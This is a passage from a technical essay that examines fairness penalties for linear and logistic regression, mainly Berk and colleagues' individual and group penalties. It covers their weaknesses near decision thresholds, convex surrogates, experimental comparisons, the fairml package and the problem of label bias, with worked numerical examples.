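The proposition does hold if one group's logits stochastically dominate the other's. This means that when each group is ranked by logit, everyone in one group scores at least as high as the person at the same rank in the other (or the same percentile, if the groups differ in size). The differences between people of equal rank then all have the same sign, so their average size equals the gap in mean logits, and the pairwise bound gives the result. With logits of 3 and 1 against 2 and 0, the gap in mean probability is 0.15, below the limit of 0.25. The counterexample fails the condition because −4 is below 2 but 8 is above it.

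The paper concludes that minimising the gap in mean logits guarantees the smallest gap in false predictions, which doesn't follow. Its experimental results don't depend on the proposition, though. The experiments used models to predict deaths among 11,594 COVID-19 patients in four age groups and measured the AUC, the probability that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived. For the three older groups, the paper's model had a higher AUC than a model that ignored the groups, and for the youngest the AUC was about the same. The later penalty by Do, Putzel and colleagues for generalised linear models squares the differences pair by pair, so the valid bound applies to it.

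### Decisions near the threshold

Even the individual penalty does not limit the gap in decisions. Suppose every repayer in group a has a logit of 0.01 and every repayer in group b has a logit of −0.01. Q is only 0.0004, and the probabilities are 0.5025 and 0.4975. But a bank with its threshold at zero approves all the repayers in group a and none of those in group b. Moving the logits closer to zero would reduce the penalty further without changing these decisions.

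A useful limit needs an assumption about how many people are near the threshold. Pick a distance δ. If two people in a cross pair get different decisions, either their logits differ by at least δ or both are within δ of the threshold. At most Q/δ² of the pairs can differ by δ or more, because each such pair contributes at least δ² to the average. Let q_a and q_b be the shares of repayers in each group who are within δ of the threshold. Then

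gap in true positive rates ≤ Q/δ² + q_a q_b

With Q = 0.04, δ = 1 and 20% of each group's repayers within 1 of the threshold, the gap is at most 0.08. If all the repayers are that close, the formula gives a bound above 1, which is useless.

A large fairness weight λ pulls every score towards a constant, which may equal the decision threshold. In the earlier steady-job example, where the constant is zero, raising λ from 0 to 10 cuts the penalty from 0.91 to 0.0002, but a bank with its threshold at zero still approves the same people.

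### Changing the scale or adding a constant

Dividing every logit by 10 cuts the penalty to a hundredth. Ana's logit becomes 0.12 and Ben's −0.05, and their squared difference falls from 2.89 to 0.0289. Ana still gets a loan and Ben still does not. Decisions also stay the same if the bank lends to a fixed number of top-ranked applicants. (With a fixed probability threshold of 0.8, they could change.)

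The prediction loss usually limits such shrinking, because shrunken logits give less accurate probabilities. But a bank that compares the penalties of two trained models could mistake a less confident model for a fairer one. Dividing each model's penalty by the variance of all its logits removes the effect of scale. This ratio is generally not convex, so it is better suited to comparing models than to training them.

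Adding a constant to every logit can change decisions but never changes the penalty. Suppose all repayers have a logit of 1.5 in group a and 0.5 in group b. With a threshold of zero, the bank approves them all. Subtracting 1 from every logit leaves group a at 0.5 and group b at −0.5, so the bank now refuses every repayer in group b. The penalty Q is 1 in both cases. It therefore can't help the bank choose the threshold, which may affect the groups' approval rates more than anything else the bank does.

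With more than two classes, even the probabilities can stay the same while the penalty changes. Suppose the model sorts applications into "approve", "refer to staff" and "refuse". It computes one logit per class, and the softmax function converts these to probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of (2, 1, 0) give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of (7, 6, 5) give the same probabilities, because adding 5 to each logit multiplies every exponential by the same factor.

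If the bank extends the individual penalty by summing squared differences over the classes, two people with these logits add 75 to the penalty, although the model treats them identically. The bank can fix this by first subtracting each person's average logit, which leaves both people with (1, 0, −1) and a penalty of zero. The subtraction is linear, so the penalty stays convex for a linear model. Ordinary logistic regression doesn't need this correction, because its single logit is already the difference between the scores for the two classes.

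### Relaxed constraints that unfair models meet

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, found similar problems with convex substitutes for two group criteria, demographic parity and equal opportunity. Both criteria compare approval rates, and an approval rate is the average of an indicator that is 1 for people above the threshold and 0 for everyone else. Several methods replace the indicator with the logit. The criterion then becomes a limit on the gap between the groups' mean logits, which is convex for a linear model.

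On an artificial dataset with two features, a classifier can satisfy this relaxed constraint and still be unfair. Shifting its decision boundary sideways changes the gap in approval rates but not the gap in mean logits, because the shift changes only the model's constant term, which cancels when one group's mean is subtracted from the other's.

The relaxation works especially badly for flexible models. In a test on 1,000 people from the Adult census data, tightening the constraint on a classifier that could draw complicated boundaries did not change the gap in approval rates unless the regularisation was strong. Lohaus and colleagues argue that this happens because a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing the scores of a few people.

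Suppose ten repayers in group a each have a logit of 1 and ten in group b each have a logit of −1. Raising one logit in group b to 19 makes the groups' mean logits equal, but the bank still refuses the other nine repayers in that group.

The individual penalty has the same problem with the constant, but this trick does not work on it. In the example, raising one person's score to 19 increases Q from 4 to 36, because the penalty includes the spread within groups. This is an inference from the formula, since Lohaus and colleagues did not test the individual penalty.

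They also examine two attempts to guarantee fairness under a relaxed constraint. Michele Donini and colleagues bound the true gap by the relaxed gap plus a term for how far the scores are from the decisions. That term is not convex, so in practice the bank can check it only after training, when it could compute the true gap instead. The limit above based on Q and δ has the same weakness. Yongkai Wu and colleagues combine a convex upper bound with a concave lower bound. On the artificial dataset, no linear classifier satisfied both unless the permitted gap in approval rates was above 1.13, which is more than the maximum possible gap of 1.

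Their own method, SearchFair, uses the relaxation only to guide training. It adds a convex approximation of the signed gap to the objective and varies its weight. They prove that, under mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with this weight. So if one weight yields a classifier that favours group a and another yields one that favours group b, some weight in between makes the gap zero, and a binary search can find it. On six datasets, SearchFair always brought the gap close to zero, and only a non-convex method matched it. On Adult, however, every method that achieved demographic parity produced something close to a constant classifier.

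A bank could keep the individual penalty in the objective while running such a search, because the sum of convex terms is convex. But searching over one weight can equalise only one rate, so the search could match true positive rates and leave a gap in false positive rates.

### People far from the threshold

*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines the error from such substitutes, the surrogate-fairness gap, as the true difference in approval rates minus the difference computed with the surrogate. For the repayers with logits 8 and −4 in group a, and 2 and 2 in group b, the approval rates differ by −0.5 and the mean logits by 0, so the gap is −0.5.

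People far from the decision boundary can make the error large, because an approval counts as 1 but a logit of 8 counts as 8. These people, called large margin points, appear as outliers in a plot of the scores. They make up 7.61% of the test data for Adult, 5.12% for COMPAS and 0.82% for Bank Marketing, which records whether a bank's clients open a term deposit. The models gave nearly all of them a positive prediction.

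Extreme scores also distort the individual penalty, but they can't cancel there, so they increase the penalty instead of hiding a gap. Compared with someone at 2, a repayer at 10 contributes 64 and a repayer at 20 contributes 324, although the bank would approve both repayers with near certainty. The penalty therefore pushes the model to lower scores that are far above the threshold.

Yao and colleagues limit the influence of extreme scores by replacing the logit z with σ(wz), a sigmoid whose value is always between 0 and 1. They choose its steepness w on separate validation data. They tested this with linear classifiers, using demographic parity as the fairness criterion. The table gives the gap in approval rates in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets.

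| Dataset | No fairness term | Logit | Ordinary sigmoid | Sigmoid with chosen steepness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 18.2 (83.8%) | 6.0 (81.0%) | 3.3 (80.2%) | 2.9 (80.5%) |
| Bank Marketing | 19.2 (91.0%) | 3.7 (89.2%) | 2.1 (88.9%) | 1.4 (88.9%) |
| COMPAS | 28.1 (66.6%) | 3.9 (63.6%) | 3.4 (62.9%) | 3.0 (62.7%) |

The bounded surrogates did better on all three datasets, but the plain logit still removed between 67% and 86% of the gap. So comparing mean logits can work well in practice for linear models, even though it guarantees nothing. The advantage of the steeper sigmoid is uncertain on Bank Marketing, where the standard deviations were 4.1 points for the logit and 3.1 for the steeper sigmoid.

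They also tried rescaling the surrogate for one group during training to shrink the surrogate-fairness gap. With the plain logit, rescaling slightly lowered the gap in approval rates on every dataset, for example from 6.0 to 5.3 points on Adult. With the ordinary sigmoid, it raised the approval-rate gap on Adult from 3.3 to 3.7 points.

These experiments concern approval rates for whole groups, regardless of label. Part of the accompanying theory extends to criteria that compare people with the same label, and Lohaus and colleagues note that their results often do too. Neither paper shows how well the individual penalty would do.

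### Closer substitutes for decisions

A steep sigmoid can guarantee similar approval rates across groups if everyone is far enough from the threshold. Suppose the surrogate is within γ of the true decision for every person, and the groups' average surrogate values differ by at most ε. Each group's average is then within γ of its approval rate, so the approval rates differ by at most ε + 2γ. Yao and colleagues give a bound half as large, but their proof assumes that the surrogate is negative below the threshold, and a sigmoid is always positive. With a steepness of 16, γ = 0.05 requires every score to be at least 0.18 from the threshold.

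The problem remains for people whose logits are closer than that. At logits of 0.01 and −0.01, a sigmoid with a steepness of 16 gives 0.54 and 0.46, a difference of only 0.08 between people who get opposite decisions. A steeper sigmoid would move these values closer to 1 and 0, but it would be nearly flat elsewhere, so gradient descent would have little slope to follow.

*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) uses a different curve, tanh(c · max(0, z)), which has the same trade-off. As c grows, the curve approaches the exact indicator, but its gradients become harder to use. The curve is flat below zero, so the surrogate has no slope with respect to the score of anyone the bank refuses. Training can still change these people's scores, because the same model weights produce everyone's scores.

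Bounded surrogates also lose the convexity that made the penalty on logits attractive. Deza and colleagues try to keep convexity while staying closer to the actual decisions. Their exact formulation becomes convex if its on-off variables can take fractional values, but the fairness requirement then has no effect. Setting everyone's variable to one half makes the approval rates look equal, so the best unfair model satisfies the requirement without any change.

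The stronger version links each person's approval variable to their prediction loss. Suppose the loss for one person is (z − 1)² and the threshold is 0. A score of 1 has no loss. To count this person as half approved, the formulation has to treat the score as an average of one score at or below the threshold and one at or above it. The pair with the lowest average loss is 0 and 2, each with a loss of 1, so the average loss is 1 instead of 0. Fractional approvals now add to the loss, and the problem is still convex. In the reported experiments, the methods predict about as well as the leading alternatives and train much faster. The formulation uses demographic parity, so a bank that wants to compare only repayers would have to adapt it.

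Another approach is to match the groups' whole distributions of logits within each label. Chung and colleagues do this by penalising the maximum mean discrepancy between the distributions. When the task was to recognise big noses in celebrity photographs, with gender as the sensitive attribute, their penalty reduced the equalized-odds gap from 21.4 to 0.5 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.4%.

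They also compared their penalty with one that treats the logits as normally distributed and so compares only their means and variances. That penalty left a gap of 14.2 points on the same task. When the task was to predict attractiveness and the sensitive attribute was age, the gaps were similar, at 11.0 points for that penalty and 11.2 for theirs, but that penalty gave lower accuracy.

However, only an exact match guarantees equalized odds. If repayers have logits of 0.01 in one group and −0.01 in the other, the squared discrepancy with a Gaussian kernel of width 1 is about 0.0004, the same as Q, but the bank approves the first group and refuses the second.

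The fairness layer proposed by Troxell and colleagues in 2026 enforces its constraint exactly instead of penalising violations. Besides the photograph tasks, they used it to predict loan defaults by small businesses. They required average logits to match within 0.01 between rural and other firms, and between new and established firms. Over 25 random splits, the network with the layer had an AUC on average 1.46% higher than that of a network trained without the constraint and adjusted afterwards. A network trained with a very large penalty predicted the same class for every firm, and its AUC was about 45% lower.

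They also adapt the method to applications that arrive a few at a time, where requiring the averages to match in every small batch would be too restrictive. Individual batches may miss the target, but a running penalty grows after each violation, so the average violation approaches the permitted level over time.

The guarantee covers only the averages. The authors acknowledge that they replaced thresholded decisions with averages to keep the constraints convex. Suppose a batch contained only four repayers, with logits of 8 and −4 in group a and 2 and 2 in group b. Both groups average 2, so the layer would leave every logit unchanged, and the bank would still refuse the repayer at −4.

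## What the experiments show

Berk and colleagues tested their penalties on six datasets and traced how much prediction error rose as each penalty fell. They published the results as curves, without a table of scores, so their findings are mostly about the curves' shapes.

### Six datasets

| Dataset | Outcome to predict | Regression | Records | Features | Smaller group | Sensitive attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
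| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Logistic | 32,561 | 14 | 10,771 | Gender |
| Communities and Crime | Violent crime rate of a US community | Linear | 1,994 | 128 | 227 | Race |
| COMPAS | Violent crime within two years | Logistic | 3,373 | 19 | 1,455 | Race |
| Default | Default by Taiwanese credit card clients | Logistic | 30,000 | 24 | 11,888 | Gender |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | Logistic | 27,478 | 36 | 12,079 | Gender |
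| Sentencing | Length of prison sentence | Linear | 5,969 | 17 | 385 | Gender |

The experiments tested the individual, group and hybrid penalties on the four datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. They tested only the individual and group penalties on the two datasets with numerical outcomes, because the hybrid penalty needs discrete labels. On each dataset, every penalty was fitted once with a single model shared by both groups and once with a separate model for each group, which makes 32 curves in all.

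The experiments measured performance with ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the records serves once as the test set. The solver was slow and unstable on the three largest datasets, so the experiments on those datasets repeated the whole procedure three times, each time on a new random sample of 30% to 50% of the records.

The reported results include each model's squared prediction error and penalty, but not approval rates or error rates by group. The curves therefore can't show whether decisions became more equal.

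Berk and colleagues may also have used the wrong columns to group the crime data, where each record is a community rather than a person. They write that they put a community in the smaller group if its percentage of black residents was higher than its percentage of white, Native American, Asian and Hispanic residents. But the columns they name, such as blackPerCap and whitePerCap, hold income per head according to the dataset's documentation, and the black share of the population is in a different column, racepctblack. If they used the columns they name, their 227 communities are not the ones they describe, and we can learn little from this dataset's results about race in the sense they intended.

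### Where fairness was cheap

The curves of error against fairness penalty varied widely across datasets. On Adult, Communities and Crime, Law School and Sentencing, error rose at a roughly steady rate as the individual penalty fell. On COMPAS and Default, error barely rose until the penalty reached some small value, then climbed steeply. The hybrid penalty behaved similarly on the logistic datasets.

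The first reductions in the fairness penalty add little to the loss partly because training without the penalty ends at the minimum of the loss, where a small step hardly changes it. In the toy problem with loss (w − 3)² and penalty w², moving the weight from 3 to 2.7 cuts the penalty by 19%, from 9 to 7.29, and adds only 0.09 to the loss. The next step of the same size adds 0.27.

That happens on every dataset, though, so it doesn't explain why the penalty could be cut so far on COMPAS and Default with little increase in error. Extreme logits may be part of the reason, because shrinking them cuts the penalty a lot and hardly changes anyone's predicted probability. Linear regression has no sigmoid, so it can't produce this effect, and neither of the two linear datasets showed the same pattern. But Adult and Law School didn't show it either, and they used logistic regression, so this is at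 best a partial explanation.

On most of the datasets, limiting the individual penalty increased prediction loss more than limiting the group penalty did, at every level between the two extremes. This is expected, because a model's group penalty is never larger than its individual penalty. Any model that keeps the individual penalty below 0.1 also keeps the group penalty below 0.1, so a bank that only has to limit the group penalty has at least as many models to choose from. The comparison is therefore not quite even, since the same limit is stricter when applied to the individual penalty.

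### The price of fairness

The penalties have different scales on different datasets, which makes the raw curves hard to compare. Berk and colleagues therefore defined the price of fairness. Let w* be the best model without any fairness penalty, and let α be a number between 0 and 1. Then

PoF(α) = (lowest error of any model with f(w) ≤ α f(w*)) / (error of w*)

A price of 1.10 at α = 0.5 means that halving the penalty raises the error by 10%. The price is 1 at α = 1 and never decreases as α falls.

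The steady-job example from earlier, where the individual penalty is 0.75w², can be worked by hand. Without a fairness penalty, the model predicts 0.75 for borrowers with a steady job and 0.25 for the others, and its mean squared error is 0.1875. To halve the penalty, the bank has to divide the weight by √2. The probabilities become 0.685 and 0.315, and the error rises to 0.192. The price of fairness, which is the ratio of the new error to the original, is therefore 1.02. To cut the penalty to a quarter, the bank has to halve the weight, and the price rises to 1.07. At α = 0 everybody gets 0.5, the error is 0.25, and the price is 1.33.

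Since the two groups are identical here and the penalty only shrinks the weight, the bank's error rises by up to 33% with no gain in equality. A plot of ordinary ridge regression next to the fairness penalties on the six real datasets would therefore have been useful, but Berk and colleagues did not include one. If ridge alone had lowered the individual penalty with as little added error, the fairness term would have been adding very little.

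The price of fairness can also be low because the features are weak. Suppose the only feature is whether a borrower has a steady job, and 60% of those with one repaid, compared with 40% of the others. The best model would have an error of 0.24 and a constant prediction would have an error of 0.25, so the price could never exceed about 1.04. Berk and colleagues acknowledge that linear models do poorly on some of their datasets, naming Default in particular.

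On the real data, the price of fairness stayed low on COMPAS and Sentencing and rose steadily on Communities and Crime and on Law School. The low price on COMPAS would be consistent with the steep climb in its raw curve if the error rises sharply over a narrow range. On Default, tightening the limit raised the price substantially for the group and hybrid penalties, but the price was much more stable for the individual penalty. On Communities and Crime and on Sentencing, the price changed together for all the penalties.

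Because the price is relative to each method's own starting point, it can be misleading when the starting points differ. Say a shared model has an error of 0.20 without a penalty, a pair of separate models has 0.19, and both have 0.21 once they meet the limit. Their prices are 1.05 and 1.11, so the separate models look worse although the final errors are equal. A similar effect may explain an odd result on Adult, where using one shared model substantially reduced the price of the individual penalty. On Law School, however, the shared model had the higher price under the group penalty.

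### Why the looser penalty sometimes lost

On COMPAS and Default, reaching a low value of the group penalty sometimes increased prediction error more than reaching the same value of the individual penalty. Jensen's inequality rules this out for the best model on a fixed set of people, but not for models trained on some people and tested on others.

Berk and colleagues give overfitting as the explanation. For a linear model, the group penalty is (r·w)², where r is the average difference in features over the cross pairs, counting pairs with different labels as zero. Training can bring this penalty to zero with weights that cancel the differences only in the training sample. Suppose a model has two features, and r is (0.2, −0.1) in the training data but (0.1, 0.1) among new applicants. If the weights are (2, 0.5) without a fairness penalty and (1, 2) with one, the change in weights lowers the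 group penalty from 0.1225 to 0 in the training data but raises it from 0.0625 to 0.09 among new applicants.

| Weights | Group penalty in training | Group penalty on new applicants |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0.09 |

The fairer model in training is the less fair one on new applicants. Halving both weights to (0.5, 1) would cut the new applicants' penalty from 0.09 to about 0.02, and a stronger ridge penalty does roughly that. Cross-validation therefore tends to choose one, and the extra shrinkage costs accuracy. The individual penalty leaves less room for this kind of cancellation because it also counts the spread within groups. (Berk and colleagues trained on a random sample of cross pairs, which would have made r noisier still.)

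Berk and colleagues chose the strength of the ridge penalty by minimising the held-out prediction loss plus λ times the held-out fairness penalty, and they found that the chosen strength grew with λ. Some of the accuracy loss that the curves show as λ increases therefore comes from the stronger ridge penalty rather than from the fairness penalty itself.

Using separate models for each group barely improved the trade-off on almost every dataset, and at some fairness weights made it worse, even though in theory it can only help. A second model may have too little data to learn from. In the crime data, with a tenth of the records held out, only about 204 communities remain in the smaller group to fit 128 weights. Berk and colleagues concluded that the academic debate over whether models may use race or gender could matter less than people expected, at least for linear and logistic regression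 on these datasets. That seems fair for average error, but it doesn't settle whether separate models would help a small group if there were more data on it.

### A comparison from 2020

*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) compares its own method with that of Berk and colleagues. The 2020 method changes a trained model's predictions by matching ranks between groups. If an applicant's predicted salary is at the 60th percentile of her group, the method replaces it with the average of the 60th-percentile predictions in the two groups, weighted by group size. If the groups are equally large and the predictions at that rank are $40,000 and $50,000, applicants at that rank in either group get a prediction of $45,000. This requires knowing each person's group.

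The experiments measured unfairness by the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the groups' predictions. This is the largest difference, at any value, between the shares of the two groups with predictions below that value. For example, if 40% of one group and 70% of the other have predictions below some value, the difference there is 0.3. Each dataset was split 30 times into 70% for training and 30% for testing. Among the settings of each method with a validation error within 10% of the best, the experiments used the one with the smallest distance.

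The table gives the results for linear regression, with mean squared error first and the distance second. The third method is by Luca Oneto and colleagues.

| Data | No fairness method | Berk and colleagues | Oneto and colleagues | Chzhen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates, by race | 0.033, 0.55 | 0.037, 0.16 | 0.037, 0.14 | 0.041, 0.12 |
| Law students' grades, by race | 0.107, 0.15 | 0.121, 0.10 | 0.112, 0.07 | 0.141, 0.02 |
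| Grades in a national youth survey, by race | 0.153, 0.73 | 0.189, 0.49 | 0.156, 0.50 | 0.203, 0.09 |
| Portuguese pupils' grades, by gender | 4.77, 0.50 | 5.28, 0.32 | 5.02, 0.23 | 5.62, 0.04 |
| University grades, by gender | 2.24, 0.14 | 2.43, 0.05 | 2.44, 0.05 | 2.98, 0.02 |

On the crime data, Berk and colleagues' method reduced the distance by 71% and increased error by 12%, which looks like a good trade-off. In the youth survey, however, its error was 21% higher than that of Oneto's method at almost the same distance. On law students' and pupils' grades, it had both higher error and a larger distance than Oneto's method, though for the pupils the difference in error is well within the noise.

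It is hard to tell what this result implies about the individual penalty, because the paper labels the method only as regularised least squares plus Berk. It doesn't specify whether the method used the individual or the group penalty, or one model or two. If it used the group penalty, the experiment didn't test the individual one.

The fairness measure is also a problem, because the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance measures demographic parity, which ignores the outcomes. Chzhen and colleagues split the communities by their black population share into sets of 970 and 1,024, whose crime rates average 0.35 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even perfect predictions would leave a large distance between the two sets. Giving both sets the same average prediction would add at least 0.012 to the lowest achievable error, which is large compared with 0.033. Berk and colleagues' penalties give little weight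 to pairs of communities with very different crime rates, so they don't require equal averages. Their method did worse in some of these comparisons on a criterion it wasn't designed to meet.

The scores are also dated, since random forests already outperformed linear models in 2020. Combined with a fairness method by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues, random forests had lower error and a smaller distance than Berk's method on all five datasets. On the crime data, their error was 0.029 and their distance was 0.13. The forest probably accounts for most of the accuracy, since its error there was 0.020 without a fairness method.

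Other comparisons of penalised regression don't show how Berk's individual penalty would do against current methods on a measure that compares people with the same label. Scutari and colleagues ran 50 rounds of ten-fold cross-validation for their ridge method and two rivals, again with demographic parity as the criterion, but did not include Berk's penalty. One of the rivals, by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues, limits the correlation between the scores and each sensitive attribute. At the strictest setting in linear regression, it kept dropping features until it predicted a constant, much as Berk's penalties do at large fairness weights. The ridge method did not have this problem. Nakamoto and colleagues penalised gaps in true positive rates in 2025, and Troxell and colleagues penalised gaps between group averages in 2026.

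### The version in fairml

*fairml* (Scutari, 2023) describes an R package with a built-in individual-fairness option called "if-berk". The package credits the idea to Berk and colleagues, but the option computes something quite different from their penalty.

The user chooses a permitted level of unfairness between 0 and 1. The package fits the model of Scutari and colleagues, with its ridge penalty on the sensitive attributes' weights, and searches for the penalty strength that brings unfairness down to the permitted level. With "if-berk", unfairness is

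Σ |y_i − y_j| (u_i − u_j)² / Σ |y_i − y_j| (û_i − û_j)²

where u_i is the part of person i's score that comes from the sensitive attributes, and û_i is the same part in a model without the fairness limit. Both sums run over all pairs of people.

The label weights are the reverse of Berk's. For two repayers, |y_i − y_j| is 0, so the pair of Ana and Ben drops out of the sum, while a pair with one repayer and one defaulter counts in full. The source code, *R/fgrrm.R*, likewise gives pairs with categorical labels a weight of 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. The reversal doesn't seem to be a programming error, because Scutari and colleagues had already described a term that grows with the difference in outcomes, and the manual for the March 2026 version (Scutari 2026, *Fair Models in Machine Learning*) still describes the option as penalising pairs with different sensitive attributes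 "and different responses".

Reversing Berk's label weights makes no difference in the simplest case. Suppose the model has one sensitive attribute, with two values and coefficient c. Then (u_i − u_j)² is c² for every cross pair and 0 for every other pair. The label weights have the same sum in the numerator and denominator, so they cancel, and the measure is (c/ĉ)², where ĉ is the coefficient without the unfairness limit. If ĉ is 0.8 and the user permits an unfairness of 0.25, the package shrinks the coefficient to 0.4, regardless of who repaid. With more groups or attributes, the label weights matter only to the extent that the ridge penalty shrinks some sensitive attributes' coefficients more than others.

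The bigger difference is that "if-berk" counts only the part of the score gap between two repayers that comes directly from their sensitive attributes. It leaves out the part that comes from their job histories and missed payments, even when that part is large. So "if-berk" limits the effect of belonging to a group, which is closer to a group criterion than to an individual one.

Users can replace the built-in measure with their own function, as long as it returns a number between 0 and 1, so they could restore Berk's label weights and the whole score. This still would not reproduce Berk's method, because the package would adjust only the ridge penalty on the sensitive attributes, whereas Berk's penalty acts on the weights of all the features.

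## Does sharing a label make two people similar?

Berk and colleagues' penalty rests on a short argument:

1. People who are similar for the purposes of a task should get similar scores.
2. Two people with the same recorded outcome are similar for the task, because the outcome shows what each of them merits.
3. So two people with the same recorded outcome should get similar scores.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about recorded outcomes, which has some merit. Ben repaid his loan as fully as Ana repaid hers, so a bank that scored him far below her underrated him. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) applies similar reasoning to group averages. If people in one group get worse scores on average than people in another group who later behave the same way, their behavior doesn't justify the difference.

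Berk and colleagues' more modest defence was that the penalty favours whichever of two equally accurate models treats similar people more evenly. This is close to true by definition if "similar" means "having the same label", but it can be false if "similar" means "equally likely to repay".

### Luck in the outcome

Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on luck, since a careful borrower can lose a job and a reckless one can inherit money. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the borrowers have a 0.9 chance of repaying and the other half have a 0.1 chance, and that the bank's model predicts these chances exactly. The logits are then ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.197 for the reliable borrowers and −2.197 for the unreliable ones. The two groups have the same distribution of logits, and borrowers with the same chance of repaying always get the same logit.

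The individual penalty is nevertheless about 1.74. Half of each group repays, so half of all cross pairs share a label. Nine in ten repayers were reliable borrowers, and one in ten was an unreliable borrower who got lucky. If we draw one repayer from each group, the chance of getting one of each kind is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Their logits differ by 4.394, which is 19.31 when squared. The defaulters are the mirror image, so

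individual penalty = 0.5 × 0.18 × 19.31 ≈ 1.74

As in the steady-job example, all of this spread is within the groups. With a fairness weight of 1, training would move the two probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to about 0.6 and 0.4.

Labels don't reliably show which people are similar here. Among cross pairs, 18% of those with equal chances of repaying have different labels, and 18% of those with unequal chances have the same label. Labels are even less reliable when outcomes are harder to predict. With chances of 0.6 and 0.4, labels match in 52% of the pairs with equal chances and 48% of the pairs with unequal chances.

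Better modelling can't solve this problem unless it removes the uncertainty about outcomes. In Kleinberg and colleagues' set-up, some people with a given list of features have the outcome and some don't, and no procedure that uses only the features can tell them apart. If the outcome is repaying a loan, and some people with each list of features repay, then any list from group a and any list from group b can belong to two people who repay. The penalty is zero only if every such pair has the same logit, which means the model must give everyone the same logit.

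We can test Berk and colleagues' defence on the same example. Say the bank has a separate model for each group and chooses between two options. The first is overconfident, giving probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 in both groups. The second gives the correct 0.90 and 0.10 in group a but 0.78 and 0.22 in group b. Their average logistic loss is the same, about 0.349. The first option treats people with equal chances identically, and its penalty is 3.24. The second gives reliable borrowers in group b a worse score than equally reliable ones in group a, but its penalty is 1.43 because its logits are less spread out.

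In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues against a family of fairness criteria with a thought experiment about chance, which *People are not coins* (2022) recounts. Each person gets a coin with a known bias, and a predictor gives them a risk score equal to the chance that their coin lands heads. This predictor looks perfectly fair, yet it violates 10 of the 11 group criteria Hedden considers when people are split into two rooms, representing social groups, with different mixes of coins. The individual penalty would be positive even if both rooms had the same mix, so in one respect it would do worse than the group criteria.

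*People are not coins* replies that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's bias belongs to that coin, whereas the bank estimates Ana's chance of repaying from other people's files. A criterion that makes no sense for coins could still help catch errors in such estimates. That is a reason to check the estimates, but the individual penalty is positive even when they are exactly right.

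Judging merit by what people do, whatever their odds, makes sense after the fact, and someone who repaid against the odds may deserve more credit than someone who found it easy. But the bank has to score people before they repay, when it cannot tell the lucky from the unlucky. This view of merit is also hard to reconcile with luck egalitarianism, which holds that inequalities are unjust when they come from brute luck rather than choice. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, suggests luck egalitarianism as one basis for deciding which people count as similar. A repayment label reflects both the borrower's choices and the borrower's luck, and the penalty cannot separate them.

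### What the records leave out

Even an outcome that involves no luck could be recorded wrongly. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the construct a decision-maker wants to know, such as a person's propensity to commit crime, from the recorded observation that stands in for it. They call a procedure fair if people who are close in the construct get close decisions. To guarantee this from the observations alone, one has to assume that "what you see is what you get", meaning that the observations hardly distort the construct.

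The label rule assumes that two people with the same label are similar. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) writes this assumption as Y′ = Y, where Y′ is the true outcome and Y is the recorded one. The rival assumption is "we're all equal", under which Y′ doesn't depend on the group, so any difference between groups in Y comes from how outcomes were recorded. Since Y′ usually can't be measured, we can't tell from the data which assumption is right.

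When the labels are arrest records, people who behaved alike can have different labels. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 released defendants, and 200 in each group reoffend. Police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in group a and 30% of those in group b. There are 40,000 cross pairs in which both people reoffended, and these people are similar if we judge similarity by behaviour. But their labels match in only 18,400 pairs. Police arrested only the person from group a in 16,800 pairs, and only the person from group b in 4,800. The penalty has no term for these 21,600 mismatched pairs, so a model can rate the arrested person as far more dangerous without increasing the penalty.

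The penalty has terms for 176,000 pairs in which one person reoffended but wasn't arrested and the other didn't reoffend, so it treats the two people in each pair as alike.

Although the difference in arrest rates is invented, the mechanism is real. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites a study of Seattle, where the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. It also cites a study that used the movement of mobile phones to estimate actual speeding, and found that the rate of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for how much people sped.

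They call this problem label bias and show that it can make a useful feature harmful. Take two people with identical arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the person is also less likely to offend in future, but still more likely to be rearrested, so a model trained on arrests scores them as riskier. In their simulations, leaving out the neighbourhood made predictions of arrest worse, but it improved predictions of behaviour when neighbourhood and behaviour were only weakly related.

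More recent work finds the same problem in other fields. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points to medical records, where poor care and barriers to access leave some groups underdiagnosed. Two undiagnosed patients would share a label, though one may not have seen a doctor. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that a standard AI model amplified existing racial bias by 10.66 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. It also notes that the label such tools predict is a new arrest for any misdemeanour or felony within two years, while what matters is whether the person will commit a crime, especially a violent one.

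Some labels are decisions that could have been unfair. In Berk and colleagues' Sentencing data, the label is the length of the sentence the judge imposed. If judges had punished men more harshly than women for the same crime, a man and a woman with equal sentences would count as similar even though his crime was less serious. A man and a woman who committed the same crime would have different sentences, so the loss would give that pair less weight.

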